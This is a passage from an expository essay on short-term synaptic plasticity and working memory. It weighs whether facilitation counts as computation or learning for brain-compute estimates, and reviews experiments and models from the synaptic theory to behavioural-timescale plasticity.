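Asking whether a change survives into the next task works well for machines, because engineers can clear the fast weights before each new text. Nobody can do this for a synapse between tasks, where the change fades gradually. With the time constant of 1.5 seconds from the earlier worked example, about 72% of the rise in u remains after half a second and about 0.1% after ten seconds. The answer for a synapse therefore depends on how quickly the tasks follow one another.

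The error test gives the firmest answer for facilitation, because the equations for u and x contain no error or reward. But it also excludes purely Hebbian strengthening, which can last for years and most people would call learning. It counts DeltaNet's corrections as learning, even though they disappear at the end of the text.

A trace's survival doesn't determine whether it affects later tasks. A surviving trace has no effect on the next task if that task doesn't use the synapse. A trace can also affect later tasks after it has vanished, as w does when it changes M before a reset. Facilitation could have a similar indirect effect if the extra transmitter helped to set off a long-term change. Facilitation left over from one trial could also interfere with the next, whereas Carlsmith describes learning as something that improves performance.

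### Why a conventional line can still be useful

A shared line between computation and learning could make estimates of the brain's compute easier to compare, even if no such line exists in nature. Accountants use a similar convention when they treat a delivery van as an investment and its fuel as a running cost, often by asking whether the item will last more than a year. The one-year cutoff is arbitrary, but two companies' accounts are hard to compare if they use different rules.

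The main requirement is to apply the same rule to everything in the comparison. Problems can arise if facilitation is classed as learning and left out of an estimate of the brain's compute, and the result is then compared with the compute a transformer uses for inference. The transformer's figure includes attention, which is how the model uses recent input. If the brain relies on facilitation for some of that job, the comparison counts all of the job for the transformer but only part of it for the brain. Classing facilitation as computation would avoid the problem, and so would comparing totals that include learning on both sides.

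The best rule also depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what a person will remember next year has good reason to sort synaptic changes by how long they last. Someone estimating the compute the brain needs for an afternoon's work would do better to ask which processes have to run that afternoon.

Still, calling a process learning doesn't make it safe to leave out. Marder told Carlsmith that animals change smoothly between modes of operation, such as walking slowly and walking quickly, and that most computational models don't capture these transitions. She didn't want a model that falls down or stops breathing when it switches from walking to running.

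## Whether working memory is held in changed synapses

A brain model without short-term plasticity would probably have difficulty first with working memory. Many ordinary tasks require remembering something for a few seconds, such as the beginning of a long sentence or a phone number while dialing it. If changed synapses hold this information, a model with constant synaptic weights will fail at those tasks, and any estimate of the compute needed to run the brain has to include the changes, whether they are called computation or learning. If continued firing holds the information, a network with constant weights and feedback connections might be enough.

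Persistent activity is the older explanation of working memory. Some neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex keep firing after a cue disappears, and in the standard models they can do this because they excite one another. But single neurons rarely fire throughout a delay, and averaging over many trials can make patchy firing look continuous. Some neuroscientists therefore suspect that information can survive for seconds in an "activity-silent" form.

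### The synaptic theory

Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed the best-known version of this idea in 2008. In their model, each item that the network can remember has its own population of excitatory neurons, and earlier learning has strengthened the connections within each population. All the populations share a pool of inhibitory neurons, which stops more than one of them from firing strongly at the same time. The connections within a population follow the Tsodyks-Markram equations, with facilitation that fades much more slowly than depression. The model then works as follows:

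1. **Loading.** An item appears and its population fires. The spikes raise u at the synapses between these neurons and use up some of their transmitter.
2. **Storage.** The firing returns to its normal low rate and the transmitter soon recovers, but u stays high for a second or so. During that time these neurons excite one another more strongly than the neurons in other populations do.
3. **Refresh.** A little background input is enough to set off the facilitated population. Its neurons drive one another into a brief, synchronised burst, called a population spike, which ends when they run short of transmitter. The burst raises u again, so the memory lasts for another second or so.
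4. **Read-out.** A weak input reaches the whole network. It carries no information about the item, but only the facilitated population responds with a burst, and other brain areas can detect which population that was.

The earlier worked example (U = 0.2, τ_F = 1.5 s, τ_D = 0.2 s) illustrates the timing. Suppose, as an invented threshold, that a weak input can set off a burst only if each spike releases at least 0.45 of a synapse's supply. A rested synapse releases 0.36, so its population stays quiet. After the example's three spikes, the synapse would release more than 0.45 from about 0.2 to 1.8 seconds after the last spike. Before then, too little transmitter has recovered, and afterward too much of the facilitation has faded. The network therefore has to refresh the item within that window to keep it.

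Whether the network needs to fire to hold an item depends on how much background input it receives. With little input, the item survives silently until u fades. With more, the population refreshes the item in regular bursts, and with more still, it fires continuously. Because the theory allows for persistent activity, it is difficult to refute. A recording of continuous firing during one task doesn't show that the same circuit never stores anything silently.

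The model is also limited because ordinary facilitation can mark a familiar item as recent but can't link two items that the network has never connected, such as a new colleague's face and name. Fiebig and Lansner (2017) raised this objection in *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation* and used an associative form of short-term plasticity instead.

### Capacity, order and timing

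Most people can keep only about four items readily available in working memory. Mi, Katkov and Tsodyks (2017), in *Synaptic Correlates of Working Memory Capacity*, derived such a limit from the synaptic theory. When the network holds several items, their populations burst in turn. A population that has just burst cannot burst again until its transmitter recovers, and the other populations must burst in the meantime. The longer recovery from depression takes relative to the time constant of the synaptic currents, the more items the network can hold. External excitation can also raise or lower this maximum, or clear the memory to make room for new items.

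The theory produces a capacity limit without assuming a fixed number of slots, which counts in its favour. But psychologists had measured the capacity long before the theory, and recovery times differ between synapses by a factor of ten or more, so getting a number near four isn't a demanding test.

The 2008 model also doesn't preserve the order of items. Once several populations are active in turn, their synapses soon reach the same level of facilitation, and nothing in the network indicates which item came first. But people can repeat a short list in order after hearing it once. To explain this, Mongillo and Tsodyks added augmentation to the model in *Synaptic Encoding of Time in Working Memory* (2025).

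Each burst adds only a little augmentation, but the augmentation hardly fades before the next burst. The neurons for an item that has been in memory longer have burst more often, so their synapses are stronger. In one simulation, the network received three items, with a one-second gap between the first two and a two-second gap before the third. The levels of augmentation then recorded fairly accurately how long ago each item had appeared.

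A second network can use this record to replay the list. Its background input rises until the item with the strongest synapses crosses a threshold, and then stays constant. The other items cross the threshold later, at roughly the original intervals, as their own augmentation builds up. The memory network can also replay the list about ten times faster than the original. Its background input drops for a few seconds, which stops the bursts, and then rises sharply. The populations then burst in order of their augmentation, all within about 250 milliseconds.

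The model needs both facilitation and augmentation. Augmentation builds up too slowly to store an item that appears for a quarter of a second. Facilitation builds up quickly but soon levels off, so it can't record the order of items. Augmentation also keeps an item stored for around ten seconds while the neurons are silent, compared with about one second for facilitation alone.

eLife published the reviewers' comments alongside the paper. One reviewer wanted to see the mechanism work in a more realistic network of spiking neurons, with noise and with differences between cells. Mongillo and Tsodyks replied that other groups had built many spiking versions of the 2008 model and that augmentation was a fairly small addition, but they accepted that the lack of a spiking version was a limitation.

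The same reviewer knew of no evidence that neurons fire in highly synchronised bursts while an animal holds something in working memory. Real neurons fire irregularly during delays and are only weakly synchronised. Mongillo and Tsodyks answered that a small population can burst together without making the whole network look synchronised. They also cited two recent studies. Panichello and colleagues (2024) recorded about 300 neurons at a time in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The remembered item could be decoded from the firing only in episodes of about 100 milliseconds, separated by gaps of similar length. Liebe and colleagues (2025) recorded from neurons in the human medial temporal lobe and found that those coding for an item tended to fire at a particular phase of a slow brain rhythm, as they might if the neurons for different items fired in turn.

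The two studies make brief, alternating reactivations more plausible, but they don't show what preserves the remembered item between reactivations. Facilitated synapses could hold it, or firing in neurons that nobody recorded could.

Grover and Heintschel (2026), in *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory*, suggest testing the new model by disrupting augmentation. This should impair memory for order and timing but spare memory for the items themselves. The test would have to use short delays, because augmentation in the model also keeps a silent item available for ten seconds. After a long silence, disrupting it would impair memory for the items too.

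### Stimulating and probing the human brain

To find out what somebody has in mind, researchers train a program to recognise each possible item from recordings of brain activity. This is called decoding. If it works better than chance, the recorded activity contains information about the item.

Rose and colleagues (2016) used decoding to look for memories that leave no visible activity. Volunteers saw two items, and then a cue showed which one would be tested first. After that test, a second cue picked one of the two at random, so people had to remember the uncued item as well. Both items could be decoded from brain scans at first, but only the cued item could be decoded after the first cue. The group then applied transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic pulse through the scalp to briefly activate the cortex underneath. The uncued item became decodable again.

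This is close to what the synaptic theory predicts for its read-out step, since the pulse carried no information about the item. The delays were too long for the 2008 model but are compatible with the version that includes augmentation.

But Fulvio and Postle (2020) point out in *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory* that the pulse brought back the uncued item only after the first cue, when it might still be needed, and not after the second, when the person could forget it. Calcium in a terminal should fade at the same rate whether or not the item will be useful later. The trace had also had more time to fade by the second delay, so the original experiment couldn't separate the effect of time from the effect of whether the item was still needed. Fulvio and Postle attribute the difference to cognitive control.

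A newer experiment suggests that items no longer needed in working memory may leave a trace after all. Fulvio and Postle (2026), in *Effects of TMS on the Decoding and Electrophysiology of Priority*, stimulated the parietal cortex of 12 people while recording their EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. The pulse made the item that was still needed decodable immediately. Items that were no longer needed also became decodable, but only after the pulse's direct effect on the EEG had passed. One would expect such a trace if discarded items decayed passively in synapses. But the information was in rhythms of 8 to 20 cycles per second, which are a form of ongoing activity, and 12 people is a small sample.

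Other researchers use a flash of light in place of the magnetic pulse. If the flash is always the same but the brain's response depends on what the subject is remembering, the memory must have changed the state of the network. *'Activity-silent' working memory in prefrontal cortex* (Stokes, 2015) describes such a response in monkeys, and Wolff and colleagues (2017) found one in people. Their volunteers remembered two items and gave priority to one. The EEG contained little or no sign of the other item during the delay, but the response to a bright, irrelevant flash revealed it.

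A network's response to a flash depends on its current firing as well as its synapses, so the result doesn't show that synapses hold the memory. An earlier EEG study, *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography*, found that the pattern after the flash didn't resemble the one the remembered image had first produced, so the flash doesn't simply restart the original activity. This is consistent with the memory being stored in another form, but doesn't show which form.

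Later researchers also reanalysed the 2017 recordings, using the power of the alpha rhythm (8 to 12 cycles per second) instead of the raw voltage used in the original analysis. They could decode the unattended item during parts of the delay, so an item that one analysis fails to detect may still be active.

Weng, Borst and Akyürek (2026), in *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance*, tested whether the alpha rhythm maintains working memory. Their 28 volunteers saw two striped patterns in sequence and knew in advance which one would be tested first. A flash followed the patterns after one or three seconds. During the three-second delay, alpha power carried information about the pattern to be tested first almost until the end, but stopped carrying information about the other after about 1.7 seconds. Weng and colleagues conclude that the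 rhythm reflects attention, and that the other pattern probably passes into a silent state, as the synaptic theory proposes.

The results for the flash fit that conclusion less well. The flash briefly revealed the pattern without priority after one second but not after three seconds, even though people still remembered it. They judged it correctly in 80.0% of the trials with the short delay and 78.8% of those with the long delay, compared with 50% for guessing.

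These figures are hard to explain by facilitation alone. With a time constant of 1.5 seconds, about three-quarters of the trace would disappear in two extra seconds, yet accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points. Augmentation, with a time constant of ten seconds, would lose only 18%. That fits the behaviour much better, but the flash should then still have worked. Perhaps brief bursts refreshed the memory at a different moment in each trial, so the decoder missed them. The method may also be too insensitive. The result for the flash after three seconds fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The recordings from the last part of the delay before that flash are only weak evidence for silence, since they were less than twice as likely if the pattern had left no signal as if it had left one.

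Even if some items are silent, the one in use seems to be active. In *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory*, Muhle-Karbe, Myers and Stokes (2021) recorded EEG from 50 people who held two items in memory and switched between them. The item selected for the next decision was visible in spontaneous activity during the delay, and the strength of this activity varied from moment to moment with how well people weighed the evidence.

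The rate at which people forget provides more indirect evidence. In *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory*, Pougeon, Belletier and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students to remember letters while judging, as fast as they could, whether digits were odd or even. The students recalled an average of 5.84 letters in the right position without the digits, 1.05 with them, and 0.48 when they also counted backwards for a minute afterwards. They had therefore lost most of the letters within about 40 seconds, but kept nearly half of the rest for another minute. Pougeon and colleagues think this favours a store that empties within seconds unless something refreshes it, like the one in the synaptic theory. But a demanding task could also cause the same forgetting by interrupting persistent firing.

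None of these human studies measures a synapse. EEG and brain scans combine signals from enormous numbers of cells, and forgetting curves involve no brain recording. These studies can show that information survives after a particular signal disappears, but not where it is stored. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, which recorded from single neurons in people, found cells that fell silent and later fired again. It lists several places where the memory might have been in the meantime, including the interior of the cells, other brain areas, and distributed patterns of synaptic weights.

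### What neurons do during a single delay

Recordings from inside monkeys' brains provide the best evidence for persistent activity. *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (Mozumder, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which this activity correlates with performance. Monkeys make more errors in trials with weaker delay activity. When they remember a location slightly wrongly, the error in their eye movement corresponds to a shift in which prefrontal neurons are firing. These correlations are hard to explain if the firing is irrelevant to the memory. But they don't rule out the synaptic theory, because in most versions of it firing refreshes the synapses, and a weak refresh would also lead to errors.

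Mozumder and colleagues then tested whether persistent activity is an artefact of averaging. Two monkeys saw a square at one of eight locations for half a second, waited three seconds, and looked towards where it had been. They were correct about 90% of the time. Probes with many contacts recorded 2,297 single neurons over 13 sessions, with an average of 177 at once.

This made it possible to examine individual trials. In one example the group pooled the spikes of 253 units (187 single neurons and 66 small clusters). Hardly any single neuron fired throughout the delay, but different neurons took over from one another, so the total was above its starting level in 57 of 60 consecutive 50-millisecond intervals. When the monkey remembered a location that this site didn't favour, the total was significantly raised in only one interval. Researchers who tested only that location might have concluded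 that there was no persistent activity.

The group also looked for moments when all the neurons that preferred a location fell silent together. Such moments would produce longer gaps in the pooled spikes than in a mix of spikes from different trials. The gaps weren't longer, and the spikes were if anything spread more evenly than expected by chance. This is good evidence against complete, shared silences, but weaker evidence against the synaptic theory, in which neurons keep firing at their background rate between bursts.

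The group did find interruptions in a different analysis, which tried to decode the remembered location from moment to moment. In these "off states", the neurons kept firing, but their firing carried little information about the location, and their preference for particular locations was about 78% weaker. Some of that drop results from the method, because the same neurons were used to define the off states. But the interruptions also extended beyond one area. Prefrontal neurons' preferences weakened by 12% when parietal neurons were in an off state, and parietal neurons' preferences weakened by 30% when prefrontal neurons were in one. Off states were more common in trials that ended in errors, and they had no regular rhythm.

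In successful trials, something has to carry the memory through an off state. Mozumder and colleagues think that firing elsewhere in the network does much of this, but they accept that short-term plasticity may also help, though less effectively. They also mention a case where silent storage seems well established. A monkey's response in one trial is biased towards the location from the previous trial, even though the firing that distinguishes the locations disappears between trials.

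### Monkeys and trained networks compared

*Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity* (Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues, 2022) reports very different recordings from another monkey. This is the Picower Institute study that came up earlier through a news report. The monkey saw an object, waited one to four seconds, and picked the same object from a set with about 99% accuracy, while 256 electrodes recorded activity in its prefrontal cortex. A decoder could identify the object from this activity for about a second after it disappeared, but accuracy then fell towards chance. A decoder could still tell the delay from the period before the object appeared, so the neurons hadn't simply returned to rest.

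The two experiments may not contradict each other. One tested memory for places and the other memory for objects, and Mozumder and colleagues leave open whether the brain stores these in the same way. The electrodes in the object task may also have missed neurons that kept firing, in the prefrontal cortex or elsewhere, which is why a failure to decode is less informative than a success.

Kozachkov and colleagues used these recordings to evaluate about 2,000 artificial networks trained on the same task. Some had fixed synaptic weights after training. Others had short-term plasticity, either facilitation based on the 2008 model or an associative rule that depended on both neurons. For each network, the team plotted over time how well a decoder could identify the object from the units' activity, and measured how closely the curve matched the monkey's.

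In the fixed-weight networks, the accuracy of decoding the object from activity stayed high throughout the delay. In the networks with short-term plasticity it dropped, as it had in the monkey, but a decoder that read the synaptic weights could still identify the object. The plastic networks also tolerated damage better, and some kept working after losing half of their connections.

The match is limited evidence that working memory is held in changed synapses. It compares the shape of one curve with recordings from one animal, and any network that moves its memory out of the recorded activity would produce a similar curve. The closest match came from the associative rule, so the result supports ordinary facilitation less. The networks most resistant to damage were LSTMs and GRUs, two standard designs with fixed weights, although they matched the monkey's recordings less closely.

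Every type of network learned the task, including the four with fixed weights, so working memory as such doesn't require short-term plasticity. But if the brain's own circuits depend on facilitation, a model of them with u and x held constant would need another mechanism to maintain its memory.

In 2019, Nicolas Masse and colleagues used trained networks to test when changed synapses are enough to hold a working memory. They let training find a solution to each of several tasks, without building in either kind of memory. The synapses could hold information for a short time with little persistent activity if the task required nothing more. Persistent activity appeared when the network had to transform what it was remembering, and it increased with the amount of manipulation required. This seems plausible for brains too, because a change in a synapse has no effect on other neurons until a spike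 arrives. For example, repeating a phone number may need less firing than reversing its digits.

Short-term plasticity may also matter when persistent firing holds the memory. In models of memory for a continuous quantity, such as a location or an angle, a group of active neurons represents the value, and random variation in their spikes makes the activity drift away from it. Seeholzer, Deger and Gerstner (2019), in *Stability of working memory in continuous attractor networks*, calculated how short-term plasticity affects this drift. Facilitation strengthens the synapses of neurons that have just fired, which helps to keep the activity in place, while depression may make it less stable. On this account, facilitation keeps the memory accurate, so evidence for persistent activity would not be a reason to leave facilitation out of a model.

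### Removing facilitation from rats

Most of the evidence so far comes from observing or simulating activity, but *Progressive overfilling of readily releasable pool underlies short-term facilitation* reports an experiment that changed the synapses themselves. In slices of rat prefrontal cortex, connections between pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 roughly doubled in strength when they received 5 to 20 spikes per second. When the researchers used a short piece of RNA to reduce the cells' production of synaptotagmin 7, this facilitation disappeared at every firing rate they tested, and so did the augmentation that normally follows a long train of spikes. The response to a single spike was about the same as before.

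The synaptic theory also depends on these connections facilitating. The human evidence supports this less well, since the matching connections in the human tissue described earlier only depressed. But that tissue may not have come from the prefrontal cortex, where synapses might behave differently.

The behavioural test was trace fear conditioning. A rat heard a tone for 20 seconds, waited through 20 seconds of silence, and then received a mild foot shock. After five such pairings, most rats learn that the tone predicts the shock, which requires something in the brain to link the two across the silence. The next day, the 11 rats with reduced synaptotagmin 7 froze significantly less in response to the tone than the 10 control rats did. Both groups had behaved alike during training, and they moved around and responded to open spaces similarly, so general differences in activity or anxiety are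 unlikely to explain the result.

This is the most direct evidence that behaviour depends on prefrontal facilitation or augmentation, but it leaves several explanations open:

- The protein does more than support facilitation. Without it, synapses took about five seconds to recover from a short burst, compared with less than a tenth of a second in normal rats. Poor recovery could disrupt the circuit too.
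- The change began before birth, because the researchers introduced the RNA into rat embryos. The circuits may have developed differently.
- The altered cells were more active after training than the matching cells in control rats, although activity in the area as a whole was lower. The researchers suspect that the altered cells excited inhibitory neurons less and so received less inhibition in return.
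- The prefrontal cortex exchanges signals with the thalamus, and this loop helps to sustain firing during delays of more than ten seconds. Weaker output from the altered cells could have interrupted the loop.

The test also measures a fear memory a day later, so it can't show directly that the rats forgot the tone during the silence. A version of the task with no gap between tone and shock would help. If the altered rats learned that version normally, the problem would more likely be in linking the tone to the shock across the gap than in learning to fear the tone.

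Earlier work showed that inhibiting prefrontal firing during the silent gap also impairs this kind of learning. The two results suggest that the task needs both firing and facilitation, which is at least as consistent with facilitation supporting persistent activity as with silent storage.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would change facilitation and firing separately, within a single delay, to determine which change destroys the memory. It would need an animal that performs a task with delays of one to ten seconds, recordings from hundreds of neurons at once, and two tools that work within a fraction of a second, one to change facilitation and one to change firing.

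One tool would remove facilitation partway through the delay. The light-activated calcium binder from the *Aplysia* and crayfish experiments could do this, though the method might need changes to work in the prefrontal cortex. When the synaptotagmin 7 group added EGTA, a slower calcium binder, to their rat slices, facilitation developed more slowly but didn't disappear. A way to switch off synaptotagmin 7 itself with light could be more effective. The other tool would stop the neurons from firing for about 0.3 seconds, which researchers can already do with light-sensitive proteins. With a time constant of 1.5 seconds, about 82% of the facilitation would remain after that pause.

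| Change during the delay | If synapses hold the memory | If firing holds the memory | If facilitation supports the firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove facilitation but allow firing | The animal forgets, even if it fires normally until the change | The animal remembers | Firing drifts or dies out, and memory gets worse with it |
| Stop firing for 0.3 s but keep facilitation | The item returns with the next unspecific input | The animal forgets | The item often returns, but less accurately |

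The experiment would need several controls. The experimenters would have to check in slices that the first tool leaves the response to a single spike unchanged, to rule out a general weakening of transmission. As a control for timing, removing facilitation just before the item appears should do little harm, because there is no memory of it to erase yet. Both changes would also have to cover every area that might hold a copy of the item. If the prefrontal cortex fell silent for 0.3 seconds and the parietal cortex didn't, parietal neurons could restore the memory, and it would look as though prefrontal synapses had kept it.

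The result might differ between tasks, or between an item the animal is about to use and one it is saving for later. For an estimate of the brain's compute, it would be enough to find one common type of task in which removing facilitation made the animal forget. To do that task, a model of the brain's circuits would then have to update u and x while it runs, even if firing holds most of the memory.

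## Whether fast changes form associations and turn into lasting memories

An animal may need facilitation to remember something for a few seconds without learning anything new. Ordinary facilitation records only that a neuron fired, whereas learning often means linking two things, such as a face and a name. An associative change depends on activity in both the sending and the receiving neuron, so it records that the two fired together. That is closer to what most people mean by learning, even when the change fades within minutes. The case for calling it learning would be stronger if such changes became lasting memories.

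### Which synapses change

Suppose neuron A responds to a new colleague's face and neuron B to her name, and both fire as she introduces herself. Neuron C responds to a different name and does not fire. Each neuron has synapses onto the other two.

| Synapse | Ordinary facilitation | Associative change |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | Strengthens | Strengthens |
| B to A | Strengthens | Strengthens |
| A to C | Strengthens | No change |
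| B to C | Strengthens | No change |
| C to A or B | No change | No change |

When the colleague walks in a minute later, A fires again. If the change was associative, A now excites B more strongly, and the name comes back. Facilitation, if it lasted that long, would strengthen A's effect on B and C alike, so it couldn't indicate which name belongs to the face.

Facilitation does help if earlier learning has made one connection stronger. If A's synapses onto B and C have weights of 10 and 1, a 50% increase makes them 15 and 1.5, and B gains far more input than C. If both weights are 1, both become 1.5, and B and C gain equally. This is why Fiebig and Lansner object that the synaptic theory of working memory can't bind new combinations. Synapses from one neuron can also facilitate by different amounts, but that difference existed before the introduction, so it holds no information about it.

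### A model that learns a list of words

In Fiebig and Lansner's associative model of working memory, each synapse has running averages of how active the sending neuron is (p_i), how active the receiving neuron is (p_j), and how often the two are active together (p_ij). The weight is

w_ij = g · log(p_ij / (p_i p_j))

where g is a constant. If two neurons are each active 10% of the time and fire independently, they coincide 1% of the time, so the ratio is 1 and the weight is zero. If they coincide 5% of the time, the ratio is 5 and the weight is positive. If they coincide only 0.2% of the time, the weight is negative, and the model treats the connection as inhibition through an intermediate cell. The averages fade with a time constant of five seconds. The synapses also run short of transmitter, as in the Tsodyks-Markram model, but they don't facilitate.

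The network represents a small patch of cortex with 5,760 pyramidal cells, divided into 16 columns of 12 groups each. A "word" is a set of 16 groups, one from each column, and the groups in a word are not linked at the start. The simulation presents a word by making the word's 480 cells fire at about 20 spikes per second for one second. The rule then connects these cells to each other, so that activity in some of them can later spread to the rest.

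In the main simulation, the network received 12 words, one every two seconds. It then ran for 45 seconds with only background noise, and a word counted as recalled if all its groups became active together. The network recalled about six words on average, mostly from the beginning and end of the list. Words also became active again in brief bursts during the pauses between presentations, and each burst strengthened them. The early words had little competition at first, so they could be strengthened this way, while the last words were still fresh when recall began. When Fiebig and Lansner prevented these bursts by reducing the background input during the list by about a quarter, the network recalled only the last five words.

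Many of the missing words were still stored. Words from the middle of the list were recalled only 20% to 30% of the time without a cue, but about 80% of the time when a cue briefly activated half of their groups.

The group compared these results with data from 500 people aged 35 to 55 who heard 12 nouns at the same pace. They also remembered the first and last words best, and both they and the model had a slight tendency to recall neighbouring words in order. In a separate experiment, people also did much better when given a word fragment as a cue than without one.

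Fiebig and Lansner tuned the model towards human performance, so the match shows that a fast associative rule can produce these effects, but not that the brain uses one. A list of common nouns is also fairly easy for the rival theory to explain, because the volunteers already knew the words and facilitation might have been enough to mark them as recent. The network had to build each word from scratch. Pairs of unfamiliar faces and names would have better tested whether people need an associative rule.

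### Fast associative change in brain tissue

The main objection to such a rule used to be that Hebbian strengthening needed more than one brief pairing, took time to appear, and then lasted too long for working memory. Fiebig and Lansner cite experiments that weaken this objection. In 2010, Erickson, Maramara and Lisman found that a single brief burst could strengthen synapses, and that the increase faded in two phases, with time constants of about 1.6 and 19 minutes. This short-term potentiation depended on NMDA receptors, which respond to joint activity because they let calcium in only if transmitter arrives while the receiving neuron's voltage is already raised.

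Both phases are much slower than the five seconds in the model. The decay may depend on how much the synapse is used rather than on elapsed time, because in work by Volianskis and colleagues the strengthening could last six hours if few or no spikes passed through the synapse. A change that fades within minutes at an active synapse might therefore last for hours at an inactive one, which makes duration an even less reliable test of whether a change counts as learning.

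A possible mechanism is mechanical. Kasai (2023), in *Unraveling the mysteries of dendritic spine dynamics*, describes experiments that Ucar and colleagues in his laboratory published in late 2021. They concern dendritic spines, which hold the receiving side of many synapses:

1. Joint activity lets calcium into the spine through its NMDA receptors.
2. The calcium reorganises the protein fibres inside the spine, and the spine swells.
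3. The swelling spine pushes against the sending terminal and dents it by about a tenth of a micrometre.
4. The pressure causes proteins that help vesicles fuse with the membrane to assemble in advance. Later spikes then release more transmitter, for 20 to 30 minutes.

The group used a fluorescent sensor to measure transmitter release in slices of hippocampus. Gently pushing a terminal with a pipette increased the release caused by a spike, but denting the terminal by more than 0.15 micrometres reduced that release. A weak sugar solution, which exerts pressure by osmosis, increased release about as much as a swelling spine did. These effects didn't depend on the calcium level, so the process differs from facilitation. Release didn't increase when a spine swelled but its neck twitched and pulled on the terminal instead of pushing it. A chemical messenger from the swollen spine should have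 increased release in either case, so this is good evidence that pressure causes the increase.

Kasai hypothesizes that this process may underlie short-term potentiation, since both require NMDA receptors, increase transmitter release, and typically last for 10 to 30 minutes. The pressure measurements, made in brain slices, show that a brief change can depend on both neurons even when it affects only the sending terminal. They don't show whether an animal uses that change to remember anything.

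### Raising release probability is different from raising the weight

In the Tsodyks-Markram equations, pressure from a spine would raise U, the resting fraction of transmitter that a spike releases. Long-term strengthening on the receiving side would raise A, the response to a full release. Both make the first response after a rest larger, but they affect later responses differently. Suppose four spikes arrive too quickly for any transmitter to recover, and facilitation is negligible:

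| Synapse | First spike | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (U = 0.25, A = 1) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| A doubled | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| U doubled | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Doubling A doubles every response. Doubling U doubles the first response but weakens the third and fourth, because the synapse runs out of transmitter sooner. An associative change in U therefore emphasises the start of the sending neuron's activity.

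*Reshaping Neural Representation via Associative, Presynaptic Short-Term Plasticity* follows up on this difference mathematically. Shimizu and Toyoizumi asked how U and the receiving-side weight should change so that a network's spikes carry as much information as possible about a stimulus. The best rule for each multiplied a term for the receiving neuron by a term for the sending neuron, as in Hebbian learning. But the sending neuron's term was largest when its firing began, and for U it could become negative during sustained firing.

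When a stimulus slowly activates neurons one after another, the rule favours connections from later neurons to earlier ones. This is because a sending neuron's onset overlaps best with the receiving neuron's activity if the receiver is already firing. Once the stimulus stopped, the simulated network could replay the sequence backwards. Adjusting U as well as the weights preserved more information about the stimulus than adjusting the weights alone.

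These results describe what would be optimal in a simplified network, in which U doesn't rise and fall with each spike. They don't show that real synapses follow such a rule, but they give a reason not to treat associative short-term plasticity as merely a quick version of long-term strengthening. A model that included this plasticity would need a U that changes separately for each pair of connected neurons.

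### An associative change that helps recall

A fading associative change can also help a network use what it has already learned. Del Gaudio, Ghimenti and Ganguli (2025), in *Short-term plasticity recalls forgotten memories through a trampoline mechanism*, studied a Hopfield network whose weights have two parts:

W_ij = J_ij + A_ij

J stores a set of memories and never changes. A (a different quantity from the A in the Tsodyks-Markram model) follows the current activity φ of the two neurons:

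p · dA_ij/dt = −A_ij + (k/N) φ_i φ_j

Here N is the number of neurons, k sets the strength of the fast change, and p sets how slowly it builds up and fades.

If J stores too many memories, they interfere with one another. A network that starts near one memory first moves closer to it, then drifts away and ends up in a state that resembles none of them. While the network is close to the memory, the fast change A strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together, which makes the current pattern more stable. If A is strong enough, the network stays near that memory instead of drifting away.

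The fast change hardly increased the number of memories the network could hold by the standard measure, which is based only on where the network can settle. It helped by stabilizing a memory while the network briefly approached it, and it worked best when p matched the duration of that approach. This fits Hara and Kabashima's finding that moderate change during recall helps, while too much stores the faulty cue.

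The rule for A is Hebbian, but the network learns no new association. All the memories are in J, and A fades once the activity moves on. So a change that depends on both neurons isn't necessarily learning. In this network, the change in A is better described as part of recall, whereas in Fiebig and Lansner's model a similar rule creates the memory.

### Lasting change from a single event

Some lasting changes also happen quickly. The best-studied example is behavioural-timescale plasticity in the hippocampus, where place cells fire when an animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. A plateau potential, which is a long rise in voltage that calcium produces in the dendrites, triggers this plasticity.

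Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, recorded from 24 such cells that already had place fields, in mice running on a circular treadmill. On a few consecutive laps, they injected current for 0.3 seconds at another spot to cause plateau potentials there. In most cells, the place field moved towards the new spot. Inputs that were active within a few seconds of the plateau became stronger, and inputs from the old field that were active about two to six seconds from the plateau often became weaker. The strengthening extended about twice as far before the plateau as after it.

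Milstein and colleagues found that place fields were wider when mice ran faster, as expected if the rule covers a fixed number of seconds, because a faster mouse covers more ground in that time. A three-second window covers 60 centimetres at a speed of 20 centimetres per second, and 120 centimetres at twice that speed.

This kind of change doesn't follow the Hebbian rule, because the two neurons don't have to fire together. Earlier experiments by the same group had shown that a plateau can strengthen inputs that arrived when the receiving neuron wasn't firing and the voltage in its cell body wasn't raised. In the 2021 study, artificially changing the neuron's voltage didn't determine whether its inputs strengthened or weakened. The results fitted a rule in which weak synapses strengthen and strong ones weaken. The change therefore associates an input with a plateau that comes before or after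 it in the receiving cell.

The effect also occurs without injected current. Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, used light to activate individual cells at chosen places in a virtual environment, and the cells then represented those places stably. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports that previously silent cells acquired place fields in a single lap while mice learned normally. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* describes a theoretical network that can store a memory from a single event, even though each synapse has only two possible strengths.

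An input can arrive seconds before the plateau and still become stronger, so the synapse must keep some record of it. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* (Cone and Shouval, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which each input leaves "eligibility traces" that last for seconds, and a plateau converts them into lasting changes. The traces are not changes in synaptic strength. They resemble the fast variable in the version of Liu and Grollier's artificial synapse that uses it only for learning. They are also an example of the quickly calculated markers that Marblestone mentioned to Carlsmith.

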